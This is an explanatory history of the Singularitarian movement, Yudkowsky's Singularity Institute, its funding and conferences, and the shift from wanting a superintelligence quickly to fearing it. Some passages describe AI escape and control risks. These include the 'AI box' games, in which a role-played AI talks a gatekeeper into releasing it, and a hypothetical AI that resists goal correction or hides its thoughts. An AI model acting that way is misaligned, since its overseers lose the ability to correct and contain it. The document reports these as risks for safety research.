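# Singularitarians and the view that self-improving AI is among the greatest threats to humanity

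## What is a Singularitarian?

Singularitarians were a small offshoot of the transhumanist movement. They wanted someone to create an intelligence greater than human intelligence, expected it to transform the world, and worked to bring it about. The group formed on internet mailing lists in the late 1990s around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A nonprofit followed in 2000, the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Other writers later used the word for anyone who expects such an intelligence, including people who do nothing to bring it about, and the two senses have caused confusion ever since.

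### The basic terms

The idea behind the name comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. In *The Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He had been using the word for about a decade by then. In an earlier passage, where Yudkowsky first came across the term, Vinge described extrapolating technology in a straight line and finding himself "precipitated over an abyss". A novelist can imagine faster rockets, but she would have to be as clever as a far superior mind to imagine what it would decide to do.

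The Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by technology, together with the upheaval that people expect to follow. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Besides computer programs, Singularitarians discussed implants that link brains to computers, altering neurons directly, and uploading, which means moving a person's memories and personality from the brain into a machine.

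Transhumanism is the broader view that people may and should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. The Extropians, its mostly libertarian wing, gathered from the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More and his Extropy Institute. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) presented their outlook as one "brand" of transhumanist thinking among others. According to a cover story in The Observer (1995), they mixed the economics of Friedrich Hayek with comic books and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), and greeted one another with a special handshake. Many took new names, including More, who was born Max O'Connor.

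The Singularitarians inherited from these circles an interest in molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products atom by atom. A glossary by More (2001) credits the term to the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who in 1986 described an "assembler", a programmable molecular machine that could build almost any structure from simple chemical parts, though nobody had built one. Singularitarian writing also refers repeatedly to "existential risks", which are dangers that could kill all of humanity or permanently destroy its potential.

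Yudkowsky put most of his hopes in AI, particularly self-improving AI (or seed AI), which can redesign itself so that each improvement helps it make the next. His definition in the *Lexicon of Terms*, an online glossary of transhumanist vocabulary, explains the attraction. Instead of constructing a superintelligence, the builders only have to construct something good enough to start improving its own source code. He also coined "Friendly AI" for a system whose goals stay good for humanity as it improves itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he tried to work out the design features such a system would need.

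*Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, edited by Gordon Worley for the movement, gives a toy example of self-improvement in which an AI designs a processor twice as fast as the one it runs on, moves onto the new chip, and designs the next doubling in half the time. If the first redesign takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. Because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, the endless series fits inside two years. This works only if each doubling is no harder to design than the last, which Worley assumed without argument, and physical limits would end the series at some point anyway. Still, the example shows why Singularitarians thought the change might come very fast once it began.

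### How the word changed hands

The word "Singularitarian" is older than the movement. An Extropian who went by the name Mark Plus coined it in 1991 to mean "one who believes the concept of a Singularity", in the wording of the *Lexicon of Terms*.

Plus did little with the word "Singularitarian", and Yudkowsky wanted to use it for a movement. According to a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky later recalled asking Plus for "ownership of the word" and getting it.

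In April 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a new mailing list in *LIST: Singularitarians* for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He had repeatedly heard complaints that the Extropians' list had too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts, so he vetted every applicant to his own list. He also barred philosophy and ethics, with narrow exceptions, and sent any debate over whether a given future would be desirable in principle back to the Extropians' list. He said the movement had plenty of brains but not much money, and he expected to relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire" who thought the subject might be interesting.

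The next year, Yudkowsky (2000) formally redefined "Singularitarian" in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He quoted an older definition, someone who "advocates the idea" that technological progress will cause a singularity, and replaced it with "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Thinking the Singularity will occur was no longer enough to make someone a Singularitarian, a point Worley repeated for newcomers.

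The name was still unsettled in September 2000, when John Smart, a futurist, asked for a formal vote on whether to switch to "Singularians". Another Extropian jokingly suggested "Eliezerarians". In his reply, *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* (2000), Yudkowsky told him to wash out his mouth with soap, and insisted that the group was not a cult and that he himself had no authority over any other Singularitarian. The name "Singularitarian" stuck, and by December 2001 More was listing it among the obvious terms he had yet to add to his glossary.

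Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, then loosened the definition again. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", and he uses the word for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. He also defined the Singularity differently, as a future period, beginning around 2045, in which technological change becomes so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil was hopeful about this, but his definition of a Singularitarian also includes a person who understands the Singularity, reflects on it, concludes that it would be a catastrophe and campaigns to prevent it.

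Both senses of the word stayed in use. *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala on the discussion site LessWrong, distinguishes the early activist stance from later uses that drop Yudkowsky's principles. By the time of Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014), however, few people were willing to call themselves Singularitarians in any sense.

### The Singularitarian Principles

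Yudkowsky dated the Principles 1 January 2000 and revised the extended edition in April 2001. In an earlier draft he had tried to make every principle an absolute test of membership that would apply even to an AI with Singularitarian goals, but he had to hedge them so heavily that most stopped being interesting. He labelled four principles definitional: Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism. The other five describe what most members thought, and a person could reject any of them and remain a Singularitarian.

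Yudkowsky's principle of Singularity did not require members to agree on what the Singularity would be. One might expect enormous economic growth that ends poverty and hunger, another might expect every human to live as an upload in a private paradise, and a third might think nobody could know. He thought these differences should matter little in practice because all three people should reach about the same plan of work. This was optimistic, and he later became much more concerned about the differences.

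Activism is a matter of degree, and Yudkowsky, apparently half in earnest, assigned percentages to it: 25% for helping when an opportunity arises, 50% for looking for opportunities, and 80% for planning and creating them. He conceded that many members' activism might, for the moment, consist of waiting for something to do.

The principle of ultratechnology holds that the Singularity is a natural event with technological causes. Yudkowsky wrote that doing something by pressing a button is technology, while doing it by chanting a spell is magic. A new personal philosophy, however enlightening, cannot count as greater-than-human intelligence because that requires some improvement in hardware. Religious believers could join, and could privately identify the Singularity with Armageddon, provided that they kept the belief out of the engineering and preferably did not talk about it much. Yudkowsky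 expected publicity to attract what he called "loonies", and he wanted grounds for disowning them.

Globalism excludes some people who seem to fit the word "Singularitarian." Yudkowsky describes a woman who expects the first person to upload their mind to win control of everything and shut out the rest of humanity, and who intends to be that person. He accepts that she is trying to cause a Singularity by technological means, but he calls her a posthumanist, not a Singularitarian.

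Yudkowsky argued by analogy with "libertarian". A man who wants liberty only for himself might do very well as a dictator, but nobody would call him a libertarian, because the word refers to someone who advocates liberty for a whole society. Similarly, the Singularity in "Singularitarian" happens to the human race. Someone who wants to be the first upload advocates a private Singularity instead.

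Globalism requires Singularitarians to be willing to share the fate of the majority, whatever it turns out to be, but it does not restrict their motives. Yudkowsky was careful about this because a number of transhumanists held selfishness as an ethical principle and he did not want to exclude them. A Singularitarian could be in it for the godhood, as he put it, if she believed that godhood was open to everyone else as well. She could believe that the first group to build AI would control the universe, if she was willing to let a fellow Singularitarian build it. She could even believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity and go on to better things, if she accepted that it would exterminate her too.

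Yudkowsky doubted that a private Singularity was possible. He thought the forces involved would be so far beyond the human scale that they would affect everyone alike, like a tidal wave crossing a pond. If so, the rule excludes only people with a mistaken plan. He included it in the definition to protect the group's reputation. He thought people with dreams of mastery might otherwise hijack the name, and that outsiders would then be correct to call Singularitarians Nazis.

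The five descriptive principles are these:

- Apotheosis: the Singularity might offer every human being endless life and endless growth, though nobody can promise it.
- Solidarity: the Singularity belongs to all of humanity, whose best chance of survival lies in reaching it as fast as possible.
- Intelligence: respect for intelligence comes before loyalty to any ideology, Singularitarianism included.
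- Independence: each Singularitarian holds the goal personally, and would carry on if every other Singularitarian died in a trucking accident.
- Nonsuppression: Singularitarians do not try to ban or sabotage the technologies that other people are developing.

The four definitional principles require only that a Singularitarian think the Singularity desirable, work for it and share in the result. The hope that the result would be good for human beings belongs to Apotheosis, which Yudkowsky did not make compulsory. steven0461 and colleagues describe early Singularitarianism as aiming at a singularity "for the benefit of humanity as a whole", which is a fair description of the people in the movement, although the definition did not require that aim.

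### Three schools under one name

By 2007 Yudkowsky had lost patience with the many meanings of "Singularity". In a blog post that September (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2007), he sorted talk of the Singularity into three schools and gave each a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

He called the first accelerating change and listed Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, the writer Alvin Toffler among its advocates. Its core claim is that people wrongly expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, because technology builds on itself and speeds up. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so a forecaster can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely.

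The event horizon school is Vinge's. For a hundred thousand years human brains have produced all social and technological progress, and once technology improves on those brains the future will become stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version it becomes absolutely unpredictable. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move, you have to play chess as well as Deep Blue does. (The example supports less than it seems to. A spectator who cannot guess a single move can still guess who will win.)

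Yudkowsky placed himself in the intelligence explosion school, with the British mathematician I. J. Good. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each event triggers, on average, more than one further event. If each improvement in intelligence leads to an average of 0.9 more of similar size, a single improvement yields ten in all before the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1 more, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117, and the number keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit.

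The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. An event horizon purist would object that she is trying to predict what a mind smarter than hers will do. A believer in the intelligence explosion would object that her curve rises far too slowly, since the engineers will by then be thinking at the speed of transistors.

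Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the schools into "Singularity paste", but some of his fellow Singularitarians had also mixed them together. Worley's FAQ, for example, draws on three different ideas to answer two basic questions about what the Singularity is and what comes after it. It opens with the shrinking gaps between the invention of language, the printing press and the internet, then describes an AI that redesigns its processor, and then compares the future to the inside of a black hole.

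Kurzweil and Worley disagree about when the Singularity will arrive. Kurzweil extrapolated from his curves and predicted 2045. Worley reported that Singularitarians expected it by about 2030, and that if it had not come by then, most of them would conclude that some existential disaster had probably prevented it. If there were no superintelligence in 2031, Kurzweil's forecast would still be on schedule, but Worley would suspect that something had gone terribly wrong. They also disagree about how the change will happen, with Kurzweil expecting a steady climb and Worley a runaway loop in a single program. Finally, they disagree about what a Singularitarian should do in the meantime. Kurzweil thinks it is enough to have thought the matter through, while Worley does not count someone who has done only that as a Singularitarian.

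The rival camps eventually had separate organisations. According to the essay *The Singularity Wars*, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had almost nothing to do with Singularity University, the teaching organisation that Kurzweil helped to found, beyond sharing the word "Singularity".

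## Who were the Singularitarians in the late 2000s?

In the strict sense, the Singularitarians of the late 2000s were the people who worked for the Singularity Institute, funded it, or regularly argued online about how to build a safe superintelligence. There were probably a few dozen of them. Thousands more read their essays or came to their conferences, and outsiders often grouped them all with Ray Kurzweil's much larger readership.

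### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the Institute in July 2000 with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The Institute, now called MIRI, says its original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose on its tax forms until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2010 the staff had become a little less ambitious, and promised to develop the "theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, foster a community of researchers, and improve humanity's odds of surviving future technology in general.

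The early Institute was tiny. In April 2001 Yudkowsky announced its tax-exempt status in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. Foresight is a nanotechnology group that Drexler co-founded. Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity Institute was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI" to other AI projects. That summer it began work on Flare, a programming language for AI, which it abandoned in 2003. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and a volunteer, Michael Anissimov, took on advocacy the next month. At the end of 2004 its balance was about $32,400. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area.

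There the Institute found a backer in Peter Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal, ran a hedge fund and was an early investor in Facebook. In December 2005 he offered to match donations to the Institute up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined its board of advisers.

*SIAI* (2011), written by a LessWrong reader with no tie to the Institute, examines the Institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009. Income rose steadily from 2006, mostly because of a few large donors. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr. gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, a total of $323,000. The reader had instead expected a broad base of small donations. The Institute ran a surplus every year except 2008, but its reserves would not have covered a year of spending.

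Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the staff in February 2011. They told him that they spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous twelve months, including $250,000 from Thiel (Karnofsky 2011). Thiel therefore supplied between 36% and 50% of the income. These figures were rough, but the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, later gave Karnofsky the exact gross receipts for 2009, which were $631,794.

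Salaries were modest. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Willey about $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Michael Vassar, who had become president in early 2009, earned $60,000. Visiting fellows got room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month. The staff said they had no immediate plans for more money, though a serious attempt to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

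Willey joined the Institute as an intern in September 2009. In November she discovered that a former contractor had embezzled $118,803, nearly a fifth of the Institute's gross receipts that year. The discovery led to her promotion to chief compliance officer within weeks and to chief operating officer the following April. The Institute pressed criminal charges against the contractor.

Readers of *SIAI* took the theft seriously, and one called it "totally embarrassing" for an organisation that aimed to protect humanity from extinction. Another pointed out that code is about as easy to steal as money, and wanted the Institute to adopt security like that of a laboratory handling the deadliest pathogens. The reply was that Yudkowsky's AI work with Marcello Herreshoff was separate from everything else, and that people more often complained he was too secretive about it.

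The secrets were still theoretical, and one of the main questions was how to build a program that can keep rewriting its own source code and still hold the same overall goal. The staff spent most of their time on other things. When Karnofsky visited, Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books, while Salamon and her colleague Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications. The fellows were thinking about how to model friendliness and why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to sort out the scientific literature on subjects such as diet, partly to show that making sense of the world is a general skill.

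Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he saw few achievements that would impress an outsider and doubted that the Institute had the right team. The staff called this a fair view for an outsider and blamed the thin record partly on their frequent changes of direction, including Flare.

### Mailing lists and blogs

Most Singularitarians met online. Their oldest forum was the Extropians' mailing list, and in February 2000 a second list, SL4, opened for people who found the first too tame. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked ideas about the future by how much they alarm people. Virtual reality is near the bottom, human-level AI and uploading are at level three, and the Singularity is at level four. He warned members that talking to people one level below their own produces enthusiasm, but a gap of three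 levels produces fear, and four "can get you burned at the stake".

Some of the arguing took the form of games, such as the "AI box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text channel and tried to talk a human "gatekeeper" into letting it out. He won twice in 2002 and again in August 2005, against Shulman, who later became Salamon's colleague. He kept the transcripts private, so outsiders cannot judge how he won or whether his approach would work on someone less interested in the subject.

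In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson launched *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about how human judgement goes wrong. Yudkowsky became its most prolific contributor, and the long series of essays he finished in April 2009 is now known as the Sequences. Much of the series has nothing to do with AI, but he had a practical motive for writing about rationality. As early as 2003, while appealing for programmers on SL4, he mentioned plans for a book on the subject that would attract talent to the Institute.

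Hanson never became a Singularitarian. In November and December 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated on the blog whether an AI could suddenly race ahead of the rest of the world. The debate is one of the few in which a well-informed critic and a leading Singularitarian examined the case for an intelligence explosion at length.

In February 2009 Yudkowsky set up LessWrong, a community blog where anyone could post. Many of the visiting fellows first came across the Institute there, according to Timelines Wiki. His fan fiction also drew supporters. In February 2010 he began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would, and at least four of the Institute's major donors in 2013 later named it as an early point of contact. By June 2010 the novelist Greg Egan had put a Friendly AI project and thinly disguised versions of the blogs into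 his novel *Zendegi*.

The blogs also drew people who cared more about doing good than about AI. GiveWell's post *Singularity Summit* (June 2010) reports that readers had asked several times for an opinion on donating to the Institute. The writer knew the subject only from the two blogs and a conversation with Vassar, but was interested in a community with so many people who thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible. This crowd differed from the Extropians of the 1990s, who had new names and a special handshake.

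### The Singularity Summits

The Institute's most visible activity was an annual conference, which it started in 2006 with Kurzweil and Thiel.

| Year | Place and date | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford, 13 May | Kurzweil, Drexler, More, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the environmentalist Bill McKibben |
| 2007 | San Francisco, 8–9 September | The roboticist Rodney Brooks, Google's Peter Norvig, the sociologist James Hughes |
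| 2008 | San Jose, 25 October | Vinge, Kurzweil, Intel's Justin Rattner, the science journalist John Horgan |
| 2009 | New York, 3–4 October | Hanson, Thiel, the philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus |
| 2010 | San Francisco, 14–15 August | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year, and the magician James Randi |

The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, and the Institute let people in free. It began selling tickets and taking sponsors in 2008, and the Summit made its first surplus in 2010. The 2009 Summit drew a larger audience than the previous one, and the 2010 Summit reputedly drew the largest so far, with hundreds of thousands more people watching the recordings online, according to *SIAI*.

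However, a well-attended Summit is weak evidence of support for the Institute's views. McKibben had written a book against human genetic engineering, and Randi had spent decades exposing psychics. Karnofsky told the Institute's staff that many impressive people had some loose connection with them, such as speaking at a Summit, but few explicitly endorsed the mission or the Institute's ability to carry it out.

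The staff answered by naming Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas. He found none that satisfied him and became a donor. The staff might also have mentioned that the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Norvig, first discussed Friendly AI and Yudkowsky in its third edition, in December 2009.

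### How many were there?

A commenter on a July 2007 blog post by the futurist Jamais Cascio estimated that "only a couple dozen" people made intelligence enhancement their first priority. By comparison, the World Transhumanist Association, the main international membership organization for transhumanists, had roughly 5,000 members.

The comment is only a guess, and "intelligence enhancement" is a slightly different test from the one in Yudkowsky's Principles. But the size of the Institute's staff is consistent with it. In early 2011, the Institute had four full-time employees, plus a changing group of researchers and fellows on little or no pay. Even with the large donors and the most committed people on the lists, the total is still in the dozens.

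A looser definition gives a much higher estimate. Keith Norbury, a journalist who wrote about the Institute's Canadian chapter for *This* magazine in 2010, put the number of Singularitarians at a couple of dozen at most in Canada and thousands worldwide. He gave the same figures for transhumanists, which suggests that his estimates were generous.

His portrait of the chapter describes its president, Michael Roy Ames, as a former computer programmer who was training as a linesman for an electricity company because he preferred to work outdoors. Ames was 45, hoped to live to "a million and 45", and thought 2015 was an optimistic but possible date for the Singularity. The vice-president, David Coombes, worked as an immigration consultant and ran the national headquarters from his century-old house in Victoria, British Columbia. He admitted that he had not thought about the Singularity for weeks.

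Toronto's transhumanists were also becoming less active. George Dvorsky, who had led the Toronto Transhumanist Association since 2002, used to get 20 to 40 people at weekly meetings, with life extension a particular draw. By 2010 he had cut the meetings to one a month. Norbury took this as a sign that both movements were declining, and noted that the newest item on the Institute's news page dated from 2007. But he may have missed activity elsewhere, since LessWrong was little more than a year old and the Summit was growing. People no longer needed a local chapter to find others who shared the interest.

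Still, popularity online did not bring in many small donations. In 2011 the Institute's fundraising page on Facebook was stuck at $9,606.01, which made it about the 350th most popular cause on the site. A staff member complained that it was behind Romania Animal Rescue.

### Neighbours and allies

Outsiders tended to treat everyone who talked about the Singularity as one group. Norbury, for example, correctly explains that the Institute's mission was to make superintelligence friendly, but he also calls Kurzweil "the most prominent Singularitarian" and presents Kurzweil's forecasts as part of the same outlook. Several of the critics he cites are attacking Kurzweil, not the Institute. One of them, the biologist P. Z. Myers, accuses Kurzweil of fitting his charts to a conclusion he had already reached, which has little bearing on whether a self-improving AI would be dangerous.

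Kurzweil had many readers, but they had little to join until 2009, when he and Peter Diamandis, the head of the X Prize Foundation, founded Singularity University. It occupied part of the NASA Ames Research Park at Moffett Field, California, and taught entrepreneurs and executives how to use fast-moving technologies. Kurzweil was its first chancellor, and its officers included the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, the game designer Will Wright and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist George Smoot. It had more famous names behind it than the Institute did, though Kurzweil also spoke at the Institute's Summits year after year.

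Another circle consisted of AI builders, including Ben Goertzel, who ran a company called Novamente and wanted to create a general AI soon. In September 2007 he also became the Institute's director of research. In July 2008 the Institute and Novamente backed the launch of OpenCog, his open-source AI project, and Google's summer programme for student coders paid for eleven interns to work on it.

It was odd for the Institute to support this if it feared that someone would build an AI carelessly, because anyone can copy open-source code. The arrangement lasted until 2010. By February 2011 the staff were telling Karnofsky that publishing knowledge generally useful for building such an AI could be dangerous and "work directly against our mission".

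In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, the Australian AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects, and that the two sides would fight a war that killed billions. Yudkowsky expected the danger to come from the machine itself and thought good design could avert it, but better design would not prevent the war de Garis expected, which would start before any artilect existed. De Garis later spoke at an offshoot of the Summit in Melbourne, but he was never part of the Friendly AI group.

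The Singularitarians' closest ally was Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom, who had co-founded the WTA in 1998, opened the institute in 2005 to study the largest questions about humanity's future, including AI among other subjects. Anders Sandberg (2024) wrote an insider's history of it, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and warned that his account was neither unbiased nor complete. Sandberg spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press. But Bostrom's staff had university posts and published as academics, while Yudkowsky had no degree or university affiliation and the Singularity Institute was still trying to get its papers into respectable journals.

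The Lifeboat Foundation, a Nevada nonprofit run by Eric Klien, had an even broader focus. It proposed a "shield" against each of a long list of catastrophes, including asteroids, engineered diseases, runaway nanotechnology and unfriendly AI, and it recruited hundreds of advisers. Many of them did little more than lend their names, so the number of advisers is a poor measure of how many people were working on the problem.

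Thiel funded several of these groups. At a fundraiser in late 2010, he presented eight organisations to wealthy guests and promised to match each guest's donations up to $1,000 per organisation. The eight included the Singularity Institute, Singularity University, Foresight, the WTA (by then called Humanity+) and a group that wanted to build cities at sea. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* gives a rough estimate of 200 guests, so Thiel would have paid about $1.6 million if everyone had given the maximum. Accounts of his support did not always make clear what he was supporting. Cato Unbound's *Peter Thiel*, a short biography for a libertarian magazine, describes the Singularity Institute only as a group that "promotes the development of artificial intelligence" and does not mention safety.

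## How did people who wanted superintelligence come to fear it?

The early Singularitarians were in a hurry to build superintelligence because they expected it to work out what was right and then do it. Yudkowsky held this view by 1996, began to hedge it in 2000 and, by his own account, gave it up in late 2002. Many of his mailing-list posts and essays from those years survive. He also wrote a series of autobiographical posts for *Overcoming Bias* in September 2008 and later collected them as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017). These posts match the earlier writing on most points, but not all.

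### Why a superintelligence would be moral

In December 1996 Yudkowsky defended the claim that "the Powers will be ethical" to a sceptic on the Extropians' list. The term "Powers" comes from Vinge's fiction and refers to minds far beyond the human level.

Yudkowsky began by observing that people pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses a room to fetch a tissue, wants the tissue because her nose itches, and dislikes the itch because evolution made it unpleasant. The chain ends there, with a goal nobody ever justified. He thought a mind clever enough to question all its goals would notice this and look for a goal that justifies itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. Such a goal would hold for every mind, so a Power that found it would act on it. Until then, its "Interim Meaning" would be to find the real one. He warned programmers against adding anything like Isaac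 Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, because built-in rules might backfire.

He wrote that the Power's ethics would depend on whether the goal it discovered could override the goals its builders had given it, but he gave no reason to think it could. He also accepted that the Power's search for a goal might fail. If human lives had no objective meaning, he said, ethically speaking he did not care "if we get ground up for spare atoms".

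By 1997 he had turned this into something that looked like a proof. He reconstructed it, with visible discomfort, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so the two options compare like this:

- Build a superintelligence: *p* × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0
- Don't build one: *p* × (the value of that if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

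The second terms vanish, so the choice depends only on the case in which life has meaning, however small *p* is. In that case someone has to find out what the meaning is. Philosophers had failed to do so in 2,500 years, so the job needed a superintelligence. Anyone who objected that it might wipe out humanity was claiming either that wiping out humanity was right, or that nothing was right, which left no grounds for objecting.

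Yudkowsky later found many errors in this argument. One is that the calculation also works if every outcome is worth 100 instead of zero, so a world in which everything matters equally would also cancel out. A more serious error is his unstated assumption that an argument able to compel any mind would be the same thing as what people mean by "right".

Bostrom put a simpler objection to him on the Extropians' list in December 1998. Some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and Bostrom saw no reason why this would stop being possible above some level of intelligence. A superintelligence might recognise what is good and still have no motive to do it. He therefore wanted its builders to give it strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival, and to take as many precautions as they had time for.

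Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He warned that the builders might get the values wrong, or that two of the values might conflict. An AI ordered to preserve humans, with too rigid a definition of "human", might keep people alive for ever, forbid them to upload or even to relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. Errors in the starting values would either cancel out or amplify, and he thought a mind searching for correct answers was far more likely to cancel them. If an AI would otherwise exterminate humanity, he gave built-in constraints a 1% chance of getting people into "paradise" instead. Even that chance depended on a ban on human intelligence enhancement. If people wanted to enhance themselves, their goals would have to be constrained too, and he put the odds of success at one in 10,000.

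Bostrom added that, moral or not, people would surely want to make sure the machines were kind to them. Yudkowsky replied that making sure of that would be as immoral as torturing children to death.

In 1998 he already feared that a slight mistake in a machine's values could grow until it ruined everything, and he concluded that nobody should write values into it. A few years later, the same fear led him to say that the values had to be written in, and written correctly.

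### As fast as possible

If a superintelligence would be moral without help, there was little reason to delay building it. Under the principle of Solidarity, Yudkowsky argued that humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating the Singularity "as fast as possible". He thought greater intelligence was inevitable, since somebody would probably build it within a thousand years and even evolution would produce it within a million. But somebody might first build a weapon that destroyed humanity, most likely with nanotechnology. He preferred superintelligence to come first because, unlike a weapon, it could have a conscience.

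He thought that if the work were delayed, a later generation would face the same choice, while people then living died of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to see the Singularity. He also thought that enforcing a long delay would take coercion, which would drive the work into secret laboratories, probably run by rogue states or terrorists.

Yudkowsky even wrote that if people somehow knew any superintelligence would exterminate them, this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal for all of humanity to share. Dying to create something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnology war. He said it might be the best choice available, but did not call it attractive.

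The revised edition of April 2001 also contains his first doubts. He recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and he still rated this "probably true". But he now rated as "unknown" whether such ethics would look to humans like kindness and love. He wrote that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up for their atoms, and that they might be right to do so.

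### Friendly AI begins as a backup

In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky traced his doubts to 2000, when he asked himself whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless.

By his own theory, Yudkowsky could have ignored them, since in a meaningless world it would not be "right" to respect anyone's preferences. But people with such preferences had a motive to oppose his project and support a rival one, and he hated the idea of a fight over the Singularity. Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute, would also presumably rather not die, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a project Atkins might regret helping. So he began working out a fallback morality, to apply only if the AI failed to find a true one.

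The result was *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Institute published in June 2001. By then Yudkowsky presented the subject as far more than a fallback, and wrote that the future of humanity was at stake.

He argued that people misjudge AI by imagining a human mind in a metal case. Humans evolved a tendency to abuse power, but an AI would not have that tendency unless somebody put it there. It would therefore have no urge to rebel as the machines in films do. But it would also lack the large mental apparatus that people use, usually without noticing, to judge that something is wrong. A sceptic might imagine asking an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and watching it turn the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. Everybody who hears the story knows that this is unfriendly, but the AI would know it only if its builders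 had reproduced whatever makes it obvious to people.

Yudkowsky did not think a list of prohibitions would be enough. He divided the work into three problems:

- **Content:** getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly.
- **Acquisition:** making it able to learn what is friendly.
- **Structure:** making it want to learn what is friendly.

Suppose the programmers tell an AI that killing is always wrong, then decide that a doctor may end the life of a dying patient who asks for it. An AI that can learn will understand the correction, but if its goal is simply to prevent killing, it has no reason to accept the change and some reason to resist it. The proposed goal system was meant to treat the programmers' statements as fallible evidence of what they intended, so that the AI would accept correction. Yudkowsky considered programmer error nearly certain and wanted an architecture that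 could recover from it.

He assumed the content would be "volition-based Friendliness", meaning that the AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, should try to prevent them, and should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. In his most ambitious scenario, a friendly superintelligence becomes a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in human space, and killing someone without their consent becomes as impossible as breaking a law of physics.

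He also wanted designers to plan for bad conditions, much as engineers design a bridge for far more traffic than they expect. Designers should assume that the AI reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours, has its own nanotechnology, can hide its thoughts, and cannot be switched off, and that they themselves have made fundamental philosophical mistakes. He justified this pessimism partly by the stakes. A 0.1% chance of an AI that six billion lives depend on puts as many lives at risk, on average, as the certainty of a traffic-control AI that six million lives depend on. But he also thought the AI would most likely reach superintelligence that quickly.

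Even so, the book is cheerful. Yudkowsky hoped that designers would look back and say they had won "cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin". In his policy chapter, he put a minus sign beside both regulation and relinquishment (agreeing not to develop a technology at all).

### High danger and no delay

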